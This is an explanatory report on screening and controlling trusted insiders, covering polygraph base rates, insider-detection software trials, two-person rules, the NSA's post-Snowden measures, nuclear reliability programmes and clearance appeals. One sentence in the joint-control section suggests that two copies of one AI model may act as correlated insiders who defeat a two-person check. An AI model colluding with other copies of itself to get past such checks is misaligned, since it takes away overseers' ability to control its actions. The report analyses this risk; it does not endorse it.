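| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The same test would do far better in a criminal inquiry. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. Good results in police work therefore don't show that an agency should test its whole staff. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

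Agencies seemed to prefer a lenient threshold. The Department of Defense reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence tests, only 290 people, or 3 per cent, showed significant responses or gave substantive information. A lenient threshold flags fewer loyal staff, but passing is then very weak evidence that someone is not a spy. In the Council's example, one in 1,000 employees is a spy, compared with about one in 1,245 of those who pass. Yet the Council found that officials widely believed passing cleared a person of suspicion.

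### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies reasonably reply that the polygraph can be useful even if the charts are unreliable. People who expect a test may avoid breaking the rules or decide not to apply. Others admit things during the examination that no record would reveal. Security officials at several agencies told the Council that the polygraph uncovered more disqualifying conduct than background checks did.

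The Council accepted that the polygraph probably had some value of this kind. But a true admission shows only that the person believed the machine worked, and they might have confessed even if it did nothing. The Council also found little scientific evidence on what makes a test deter people. A spy who isn't deterred and doesn't confess would probably pass a lenient test. The Council thought Robert Hanssen could have done serious damage before being caught even if he had taken three tests during his 15 years of spying.

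The government still uses the polygraph. ODNI's Security Executive Agent Directive 2, issued in 2014, lets agency heads use it when deciding who may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. Some tests cover only counterintelligence subjects such as espionage and sabotage, while others also cover crime and drugs. Because adjudicators can't refuse a clearance on the charts alone, a bad result should lead to further investigation.

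The Department of Energy changed its polygraph programme more than most agencies did. Congress told it to revise the programme in light of the Council's review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). In 2006 the department largely stopped routine screening and kept the polygraph mainly for cases where it had a specific reason to test someone.

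### Searching computer logs for insiders

Software can examine every employee every day, which no polygraph examiner could do. The most realistic public trials came from Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. An unnamed company supplied anonymised records of what about 5,500 people did on their work computers, roughly 1,000 actions per person each day.

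The researchers needed wrongdoers whose identity they could check, so an independent team led by CERT simulated them. The team wrote stories based on known cases and added matching activity to the records of real employees. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes the method. The people building the detectors didn't learn which employees the team had chosen until after submitting their results.

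Senator, Goldberg and colleagues report the first results in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. In September 2012, the inserted wrongdoing involved 13 users on 98 "user-days" (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). Each detector ranked all the user-days from most to least suspicious. The table compares two of the detectors, using the same accuracy scale as the polygraph example.

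| Detector | Accuracy index | Inserted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual behaviour | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Search for a group stealing designs | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Despite the index of 0.970, an analyst who had time to check only the first 500 user-days would have found just three of the 98. Finding the 72 would have meant checking 5,000, which at ten minutes each is more than 800 hours for one month's data. The detector with the lower index would have been much more useful to a small team, but it had an advantage because the inserted case happened to resemble the kind of theft it was designed to detect.

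A hub doesn't have to find every suspicious day, since one may be enough to open a case. In October 2012 the test team inserted two groups of three people who were secretly planning to start a rival company. Young, Memory and colleagues found in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that the best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th, out of about 150,000. However, the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the answers, and the best one changed from month to month. When they combined many detectors into a single ranking, its accuracy index ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 over eight months.

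The trials later grew to 16 months and 54 inserted cases. Even then, Goldberg, Young and colleagues acknowledged in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that they couldn't measure the true false-alarm rate, because they didn't know whether any of the real employees were doing something wrong. If a real employee had been stealing, an alarm about them would have been counted as false.

Insider-detection software is rarely tested on a real insider. In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues ran their software on the records of a multinational company with 16,000 employees, one of whom had admitted wrongdoing. Their largest artificial data set had 20,000 entries a day, but the company's file-access logs had more than 750,000. They kept only the 44,000 daily entries from users who had logged in, and they had to replace some of their measures because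 the real logs recorded different information. Detecting one known insider would show that the software can work, but one case isn't enough to estimate its sensitivity.

### Why simulated data flatters a detector

Companies rarely let outsiders study their staff, so most researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. It simulates the computer records of a large organisation over 500 days, with a few invented insiders. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Glasser and Lindauer made the first version for the ADAMS programme. They had no comparable real data, so they chose many of the settings by judgement, and the result was much cleaner than the real records the programme used later.

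They also explain that researchers can use such data to test whether software finds the people who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious insiders, because the answer depends on what the designers put in the data.

The number of insiders matters even more. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the dataset. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders, and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 are. For each population, Bayes' formula gives the share of alarms that would be false with the imaginary test from the start of this section, which has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity.

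| Population | Base rate | Share of flagged people who are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| CERT version 4.2 | 7% | 87% |
| CERT version 6.2 | 0.125% | 10% |
| The million cleared people | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. A researcher who used only version 4.2 could honestly report that most alarms were true, but a government that bought the software would find that almost all were false. Jurišić and Tomičić also found that researchers rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider, the number a hub most needs.

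A result from January 2026 shows the same problem with real software. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* reports that its system caught 81.4 per cent of the insiders in version 4.2 of the CERT data, and that 57.6 per cent of the people it flagged were insiders. That is 57 insiders caught and 42 innocent users flagged. At the same error rates, among the million cleared people, the system would catch 81 insiders and wrongly flag about 45,000 others. The paper also describes the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise, which makes the result look closer to everyday use than it is.

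Simulated employees are also easier to understand than real ones. *Chimera* (2025) found that the CERT logs have believable patterns of activity but little meaningful content. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the logs also lack the chat threads and project tickets found in a modern company's systems. Both projects use software to generate richer records, which should give detectors a harder test, but the designers still decide what an insider does.

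The way researchers divide their data can raise scores further. Many shuffle the records, then train the software on some and test it on the rest. The software may then be trained on events from June and tested on events from May, but in real use it would never have data from the future. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones is fairer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that random splits can greatly inflate results. Its evidence concerns attacks on networks, but the same mistake would affect a search for insiders.

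Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least useful score. In version 6.2, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

### What a manager can choose

A manager can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone acts on it, but can't change how rare spies are. In the polygraph example, moving from the lenient to the strict threshold catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. That could be worthwhile for the few people who control nuclear weapons but absurd for an office that handles little of value. The National Research Council pointed out that mistakes usually do less harm with applicants than with trained staff, whose skills are hard to replace.

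The order of tests mainly affects cost. Suppose an automated record check costs $10 and an interview costs $1,000, and that the two tests are independent and each as accurate as the imaginary test. Checking the records of a million people first and then interviewing the 10,089 flagged would cost about $20 million. Interviewing everyone first would cost about $1 billion, and the same people would fail both tests.

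An agency can also start with a group that has a higher base rate, such as the 198 employees with access to the cases that Ames betrayed. If the spy was certain to be one of the 198, the imaginary test would have had a 90 per cent chance of flagging him and would have flagged about two innocent colleagues. Testing a smaller group whose base rate is no higher reduces the total number of false alarms, but each loyal person tested is just as likely to fail.

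The manager also chooses what happens to someone who is flagged. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years, according to an official commission that the National Research Council cites. In the example of a million people, a half-hour records check on each of the 9,999 innocent people flagged would take about 5,000 hours. If each of them were suspended for three months, the government would lose about 2,500 years of work.

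## Limiting what one trusted person can do

Vetting and screening will always miss some harmful insiders. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, two of the ten spies passed even with the strict threshold. So agencies also limit how much damage one trusted person could do. These limits apply to everyone in a given post, so they can work even when nobody suspects the harmful insider.

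### Dividing access and authority

Need-to-know rules and compartments limit what cleared people may read. Least privilege applies the same idea to what they may do. Each account gets only the permissions its user's work requires, and only for as long as the work lasts. For example, an engineer might get control of a server for a two-hour repair and lose it afterwards.

Separation of duties divides a process so that nobody can complete it alone. In a purchasing office, the employee who orders equipment doesn't approve the payment. In an IT department, an administrator shouldn't be able to delete the logs of her own actions.

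The two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive step, such as opening a vault or working on a warhead. Each must know enough to recognise when the other is doing something wrong, because a guard who can't tell a repair from sabotage can describe what happened afterwards but is unlikely to stop the sabotage.

### Snowden and the administrator problem

Compartments offer much less protection against the people who run the computers. An administrator has to copy, move and repair files, including files she has no reason to read.

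Edward Snowden took advantage of this. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports that an NSA contractor in Hawaii removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The number Snowden passed to journalists is disputed. According to an NSA memorandum to Congress, a civilian colleague typed his own password at Snowden's terminal, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

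The NSA responded with 40 security measures, which it called Secure-the-Net. Its director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency would cut the number of its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate much of their work. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures.

Auditors then checked seven that concerned privileged access, meaning more control over a system than ordinary work requires. They visited four sites.

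| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they didn't need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done, but not for all high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
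| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The auditors found unlocked server racks inside the data centres at three of the four sites. Even if two people entered the room together, either could then reach the equipment alone.

The NSA could not show that it had cut the number of privileged users, because it no longer had the manual spreadsheet it had used to count them. It withdrew many users' privileges and made them apply again, then treated the new count as a reduction. The number rose steadily afterwards. The NSA's list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so it compared the number of new applications with an estimate it couldn't support and declared that reduction complete too.

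The NSA replied that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that no plan could remove all insider risk. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted both points but said the agency still needed a strategy and a way to measure progress. Government Executive (2017) reported the findings after the department released a redacted version of the audit. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency still hadn't properly implemented two-person access to its data centres and equipment rooms.

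An agency can reduce the risk from administrators without removing them. It can encrypt files and give the keys to someone else, so that an administrator can copy the files but not read them. It can also require a second person to approve any large transfer.

### The arithmetic of joint control

Suppose each employee has a chance p of being disloyal. If an action requires two people and their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is p². If p is 1 in 1,000, requiring a second person reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

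Engineers use the same calculation for backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100.

Unlike brake circuits, people can befriend or recruit each other, so one person's disloyalty can make another's more likely. If q is the chance that the second person is disloyal when the first one is, the risk that both are disloyal is p × q. If q is 10 per cent, that risk is 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if the two were independent but still a tenth of the risk with one person in control. Friendship, family ties, a shared grievance or a common recruiter can all raise q. Two copies of one AI model may be an extreme case, as a later section explains.

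Conspiracies are common enough to matter. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn and the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes. One of the guide's cases is the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards acting together.

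Joint control can also fail when both people are loyal. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the two men to help. An accurate estimate of p would not have included this risk.

A more ordinary problem is that a loyal partner may not be watching. If the chance of that is s, the chance that the pair fails is about 2 × p × s, because either person could be the disloyal one. If partners fail to watch a fifth of the time, the risk is about 1 in 2,500, rather than the 1 in a million given by p². If they fail to watch more than half the time, the pair is riskier than one person alone, because adding a second person roughly doubles the chance that someone is disloyal, and the loyal partner is watching less than half the time. The real risk could be higher,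 since a disloyal employee can wait until the partner is distracted.

These sums suggest changing the pairs often, keeping relatives and close friends apart, and choosing the two people from different units. Employers can also test whether partners object when someone deliberately breaks a procedure. The drawbacks are that the work needs twice as many people and either partner can hold it up.

### When extra guards make a site less secure

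After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure.

Part of his argument follows from probability. If a site has n guards and each has an independent chance p of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, this chance is 0.5 per cent for 5 guards, 2 per cent for 20 and 9.5 per cent for 100.

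Sagan compared the guards to aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided that two engines would make its 777 safer than three or more. Engineers use the term "common-mode error" for a fault that disables every component.

The formula is correct whenever the guards' loyalties are independent, but adding guards reduces security only if one traitor can do enough damage alone to outweigh the protection the others add, as a guard who can switch off the alarms and open the gate might. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied with a different case, in which three attackers face a guard force and one guard changes sides. The site is in serious trouble if it has five guards, but one turncoat should make little difference if it has 20.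 A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, and Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear-weapons guards use a three-person rule.

A security manager should therefore limit the number of people who could cause a disaster alone. Hiring more guards increases that number only if the new guards get enough access to cause one.

Sagan gave two other reasons for caution. One was "social shirking", in which people make less effort because they expect colleagues to do the work. The other was overcompensation, in which managers take bigger risks because they trust their backups. He thought this happened before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Managers who worried that cold weather might affect a rubber seal were reassured by the second seal behind it, but the cold had weakened both.

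Nobody knows how strong these effects are among guards. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each new guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and the whole force becomes useless at six. Bunn showed that if each new guard instead reduces colleagues' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force never collapses. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. But he also added to Sagan's list, pointing out that a site hiring in a hurry may skimp on background checks, which would raise p.

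Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the argument in a computer simulation. Security rose at first as the site hired guards, then fell as infiltrators got in. Shirking made the decline worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause one. The model assumes that a site's ability to supervise its guards stays the same as their number grows, which makes infiltration easier with every hire. The simulation therefore shows what happens when supervision doesn't keep up with hiring, but it doesn't show that supervision usually falls behind.

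### The strictest programmes

Nuclear weapons justify controls that would be excessive almost anywhere else. The Department of Defense runs the Personnel Reliability Program for people who guard, maintain, move or could launch the weapons. A certifying official, often a commander, vouches for each person's reliability. Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff watch for changes in the person day to day and must report them. The official can take someone off nuclear duties immediately.

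The Department of Energy, which builds the weapons, has its own version, the *Human Reliability Program* (2004). It covers people who work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives, and people who guard, transport or can reach the most strictly protected quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It also covers people who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. Before adding any other kind of post to the program, managers must consider whether physical or administrative controls would make the extra vetting unnecessary.

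| When | What the programme requires |
|---|---|
| Before starting | A "Q" clearance, drug and alcohol tests, a psychological test and interview, and no hallucinogens in the past five years |
| Day to day | No alcohol for eight hours before scheduled work on nuclear explosives; prompt reports of any condition that needs medication and of worrying behaviour by colleagues |
| At random, at least once every 12 months | Drug and alcohol tests, with two hours to appear |
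| Every year | Reviews by a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist, a programme manager and a security specialist |
| Every third year | Another written psychological test |
| After five days' sick leave | A visit to the programme's doctor or psychologist before returning |

Anyone with an alcohol reading of 0.02, a quarter of the usual American limit for drivers, is sent home for 24 hours. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

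A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately remove them from these duties and bar them from the areas that hold the material, even with an escort. The programme's manager must be told within 24 hours. Officials then reinstate the person, require treatment or other steps, or revoke the certification. Temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay, which should make supervisors more willing to use it.

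The standard for certification is higher than for a clearance, and someone can lose certification but keep a "Q" clearance. At a hearing, the employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge cannot consider evidence that the person has reformed since the decision. An applicant for a clearance, by contrast, can improve their case by paying off debts before the hearing.

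Published removal rates are mostly old. Defense Department figures collected by the economist Lloyd Dumas show that the department's programme permanently removed roughly 3 to 5 per cent of its members each year from 1975 to 1990. It removed people for reasons ranging from drug use to poor health, so these rates don't measure how often it found traitors.

Certification also misses some dangerous people. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes Herbert Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. The base had 1,700 nuclear weapons and 5,000 service members, just over a fifth of whom were certified. Within a year, certified members committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. These four cases can't show how many dangerous people the programme had kept away from the weapons.

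The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites but doesn't certify anyone. It first published guidance on insiders in 2008, and the current version is Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G (Rev. 1), from 2020. The guidance covers preventive measures, which aim to keep potential offenders out and reduce their opportunities, and protective measures, which aim to detect, delay and stop an act under way. The 2008 edition stresses that insiders have access, authority and knowledge of the site, so they can choose the weakest target and the best moment. It also distinguishes passive insiders, who only supply information, from active ones, who may or may not be willing to use violence.

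American rules in this area are under review. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the Human Reliability Program rule to expire in five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the measure in July and will use ordinary rulemaking instead, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). For civilian nuclear sites, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes fewer random drug tests for most employees.

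### Worst practices and the anthrax letters

Sagan said at a panel published by CISAC (2017), a Stanford security-research centre, that his exchange with Bunn over guards made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders. Their guide to worst practices draws ten lessons from real failures. Six warn against assuming that serious insiders exist only in other organisations, that background checks solve the problem, that colleagues will act on obvious warning signs, that insiders never conspire, that morale doesn't matter, or that staff follow the rules. The other four warn against relying on a single safeguard, forgetting that insiders know how the safeguards work, looking only for malice, and neglecting plans to limit the damage.

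At a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn saw two radiation detectors outside a vault of weapons-grade material. Staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work next door set it off, so any insider would have known that a theft was less likely to be detected that day. Researchers who tested 120 types of tamper-evident seal could defeat every one, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it.

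Tests can mislead too. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard contractor learned the details of mock attacks up to three weeks ahead and told its guards which buildings the attackers would target. The guards earned "outstanding" scores and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the same plant. The alarms worked, but the guards had stopped checking them because a new system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one.

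Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, is their example of an insider who may not have meant to do the harm he caused. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, killing five people and sickening at least 17 others. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the evidence. A 2011 scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

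If the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the anthrax, he did it without any sympathy for America's enemies. Bunn and Sagan think he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat, which would have helped his vaccine work and his standing. They also think he would have killed far more people if killing had been his aim. Schouten, more cautiously, writes that nobody has determined his specific motives. Either way, disloyalty was the wrong thing to check for, whereas limits on access don't depend on motive. According to the Justice Department, Ivins spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. An enforced two-person rule would have prevented that.

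### What the limits cost

Barriers that keep secrets from a spy can also keep them from colleagues who need them. By early 2000, CIA officers knew that one future September 11 hijacker had an American visa, and in March they learned that another had flown to Los Angeles. They didn't put the men on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks blamed a culture of "need to know" and called for more sharing. Agencies opened up their networks, and Chelsea Manning took the documents she leaked from one of them. The NSA's reply to its auditors also listed the shift to "need to share" among the changes that had complicated its work.

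Barriers can even protect a dangerous insider. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. One FBI-led task force had found his emails to a suspected terrorist, but another was responsible for the case, and each thought the other was monitoring him. The only inquiry was a review of his official evaluations, which were all positive. Nobody interviewed him or spoke to his colleagues, and detailed files on his behaviour stayed at his local unit.

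Limits on copying disrupt work less than limits on reading. Manning and Snowden each took far more than anyone could read for work, so requiring two people to approve large transfers would have hindered them while hardly slowing an analyst who reads a dozen reports a day. Putting reports in a new compartment, which only approved people can read, might keep that analyst from one she needs. But a limit on large transfers would not have stopped Aldrich Ames, who exposed key sources in a single delivery of documents. To protect sources from a spy like him, an agency has to restrict who learns their names.

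## Acting on a concern: support, suspension, revocation and appeal

When an agency has reason to worry about a particular person, the usual limits on access may not be enough. Its other options range from a private talk to prosecution.

### From a conversation to a prosecution

The table lists the usual American responses, mildest first.

| Response | Who usually decides | Case for acting early | Case for waiting |
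|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Supervisor | The problem may still be small | It could warn a spy |
| Help with debt, drinking or health | Supervisor or hub suggests it, and the employee accepts or declines | It may ease the pressure that makes someone vulnerable | Very little, unless there are signs of a crime |
| Closer supervision | Supervisor | It deters misuse | It takes colleagues' time and can cause resentment |
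| Reduced access | Manager responsible for the material or system | It limits the damage but lets the person keep working | A spy may realise that someone is suspicious |
| Suspension of access | Agency head or security officials; in the armed forces, often a commander | It stops further access during an inquiry | Most people who set off an alert are innocent |
| Revocation of the clearance | Adjudicators | The person can't regain access by changing jobs | The reasons must survive an appeal |
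| Dismissal | Employing agency or company | It gets the person off the site and the network | A dismissed employee may retaliate, and is harder to watch |
| Prosecution | Justice Department | It punishes the offender and may deter others | A trial can expose more secrets |

A technician's debts might be growing because her husband has lost his job. Her supervisor can suggest the employee assistance programme, a confidential service that offers short-term counselling and refers people to financial or legal advisers. A repayment plan would make her harder to bribe, and under the adjudicative guidelines it would count in her favour if officials later questioned her clearance. Because the service is confidential, the hub learns little from it, but fewer people would use it if it reported to the hub.

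The more a response would harm an innocent person, the surer an agency needs to be before it acts. Suppose p is the chance that a flagged person is harmful, H is the harm that the response would prevent if they are, and C is the harm it would do if they are not. The response is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, so p must exceed C ÷ (H + C).

Suppose the harm would be $5 million and suspending a loyal employee for three months costs $50,000. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is harmful is above about 1 per cent. Blocking the same person from copying files to portable drives might cost only $500. Even if the block prevented only half the harm, it would be worthwhile at a chance of 0.02 per cent. In the imaginary screening test described earlier, 0.9 per cent of alarms are correct, so an alarm would justify the block but not quite the suspension. This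 calculation leaves out fairness and the risk that colleagues will stop reporting concerns if they see a report ruin someone innocent.

Delaying a suspension makes sense mainly when investigators are already watching the person closely. In late 2000 the FBI obtained evidence against Robert Hanssen from a Russian source, including a recording of his voice. In January 2001 it moved him to an invented job at headquarters instead of suspending him, and gave him an assistant who secretly reported on him. Agents arrested him the next month, just after he left a package of classified papers under a footbridge in a Virginia park. They recovered the papers, and prosecutors had evidence of an actual delivery. Jack Teixeira's supervisors also left him in his job, but nobody was monitoring what he printed.

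Prosecutors sometimes have to choose between pursuing a conviction and protecting a secret, because a defendant may be entitled to use classified evidence in court. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary instead. If no summary would be fair to the defendant, the Justice Department may have to drop charges, but the employee's agency can still revoke the clearance and dismiss the employee.

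### Assessing the damage

After confirming that someone betrayed secrets, officials carry out a damage assessment. They list everything the insider could reach, then use logs and interviews to narrow the list to what the insider opened, copied and passed on. If the logs are poor, officials have to assume that the insider passed on everything on the list. They warn or move people whose names the insider knew, change the codes and methods the insider exposed, and recheck intelligence from sources that an adversary may have taken over.

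The CIA's assessment of the Ames case found damage beyond the execution of sources. Moscow had used agents it controlled to feed the CIA information. The agency's director, John Deutch, told Congress in 1995 that CIA officers had passed dozens of these agents' reports to policymakers without warning that the sources were suspect.

The offender often knows more about the damage than anyone else, so prosecutors may offer a lighter sentence in return for a full account. Hanssen avoided a possible death sentence in 2001 by pleading guilty and agreeing to tell investigators what he had given away. Investigators still have to check the account, since the offender may be protecting someone.

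Agencies may exaggerate the damage from a leak to support a long sentence or play it down to avoid embarrassment. In 2010 officials warned that Chelsea Manning's disclosures could cost lives. Robert Carr, the general who led the Defense Department's review, testified at her sentencing hearing in 2013 that he knew of nobody killed because the documents named them. That doesn't rule out other harm, such as informants who stopped talking to Americans.

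### Contesting the loss of a clearance

Executive Order 12968 gives people who face the denial or revocation of a clearance a way to contest it.

1. The agency sends a statement of reasons, a written explanation as detailed as national security permits.
2. The person may ask for the documents behind it and may hire a lawyer at their own expense.
3. The person replies in writing, and can appear in person before an official who didn't investigate the case.
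4. If the answer is still no, the agency must explain why in writing.
5. The person may then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

An agency head can withhold any of these steps by personally certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security. The order does not allow anyone to challenge that certification.

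Contractors' employees get a fuller hearing because of a case brought by William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance, and then his job at a defence company, over alleged communist associations. Officials relied on statements from informants he had no chance to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gives contractors' employees a hearing and, with some exceptions, the right to cross-examine witnesses against them.

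Under its main published rules, the Department of Defense still treats contractors differently from its own staff. A 1992 directive covers contractors, and a 2017 manual covers staff.

| | Contractor's employee | Defense Department civilian or service member |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A full hearing before an administrative judge | An optional personal appearance before an administrative judge |
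| Who decides afterwards | The judge | An appeal board, after the judge makes a recommendation |
| Further appeal | To a separate Appeal Board, which looks for errors and takes no new evidence | None |
| Protection of the job | Depends on the company | For most civilians, notice and a chance to reply before dismissal |

A contractor's employee gets a better hearing than a government employee but usually has less job security. A company that can't bill the government for someone without access may let him go long before a judge hears the case. Even if he then wins back his eligibility, he might have no employer to sponsor his access.

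In Britain, existing staff and contractors can appeal a refused clearance to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel after using their department's own appeal process. The panel can only make recommendations, and job applicants can't use it. In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency investigates complaints about refused clearances.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

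*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) explains why most American clearance disputes never get a full review outside the executive branch. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his past drinking and his failure to disclose some earlier convictions. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that reviews the dismissal of federal employees.

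The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could not review whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had refused it, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the proper dismissal procedure, and whether it had respected any right to transfer to a less sensitive post. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about someone's future behaviour, which outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess. He also traced the power to control secrets to the president's role as commander in chief. But he allowed that Congress could provide for more review.

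Egan's case was about a board's powers under a statute, and he didn't ask the Supreme Court to decide a constitutional claim. Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the court ruled on the case of a CIA technician whom the agency had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. It held that he couldn't challenge the dismissal as an abuse of the director's discretion, but that courts could hear his constitutional claims. Judges have disagreed ever since about how far that exception applies to clearance disputes.

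In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court also extended *Egan* to sensitive posts that involve no classified information. The employees in the case were an accounting technician and a worker at a military grocery store. Agencies decide which of their own posts are sensitive, so the ruling lets them deny many ordinary employees full review by designating their jobs as sensitive.

Courts can still require an agency to follow its own procedures. The CIA and ODNI fired intelligence officers over their assignments to diversity and accessibility work. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring both agencies to let the officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. Law360 later reported that the government had asked the full court to reconsider.

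### Whistleblowers

An employee who finds evidence of wrongdoing in a secret programme may lawfully report it to a superior, an inspector general or, through set procedures, the congressional intelligence committees. Giving classified documents to a journalist isn't protected, even if the documents expose a crime. But an analyst gathering files for an inspector general can set off the same monitoring alert as one gathering them for a newspaper.

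Executive Order 13587 prohibits targeting lawful disclosures but gives employees no right to enforce that prohibition in court, according to the text published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

A 2012 directive from President Obama banned agencies from using security clearances to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and Congress made the ban law in 2014. An employee who suspects retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general and then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. If the agency accepts that it retaliated, it must correct the harm, and compensation can reach $300,000. But the panel can only make recommendations, and the law gives the employee no right to take the case to court. The employee may also be without access for the whole process, which could discourage colleagues from reporting even if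 the complaint eventually succeeds.

### The clearances President Trump withdrew

In 2025 President Trump used clearances against people and firms he saw as opponents. In February he told intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who had brought criminal charges against Trump. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounts this in its opinion on WilmerHale, another law firm. Trump then issued orders against several more firms. The orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey threatened their lawyers' clearances, their access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts.

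On 22 March Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". The list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and Antony Blinken, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the intelligence whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

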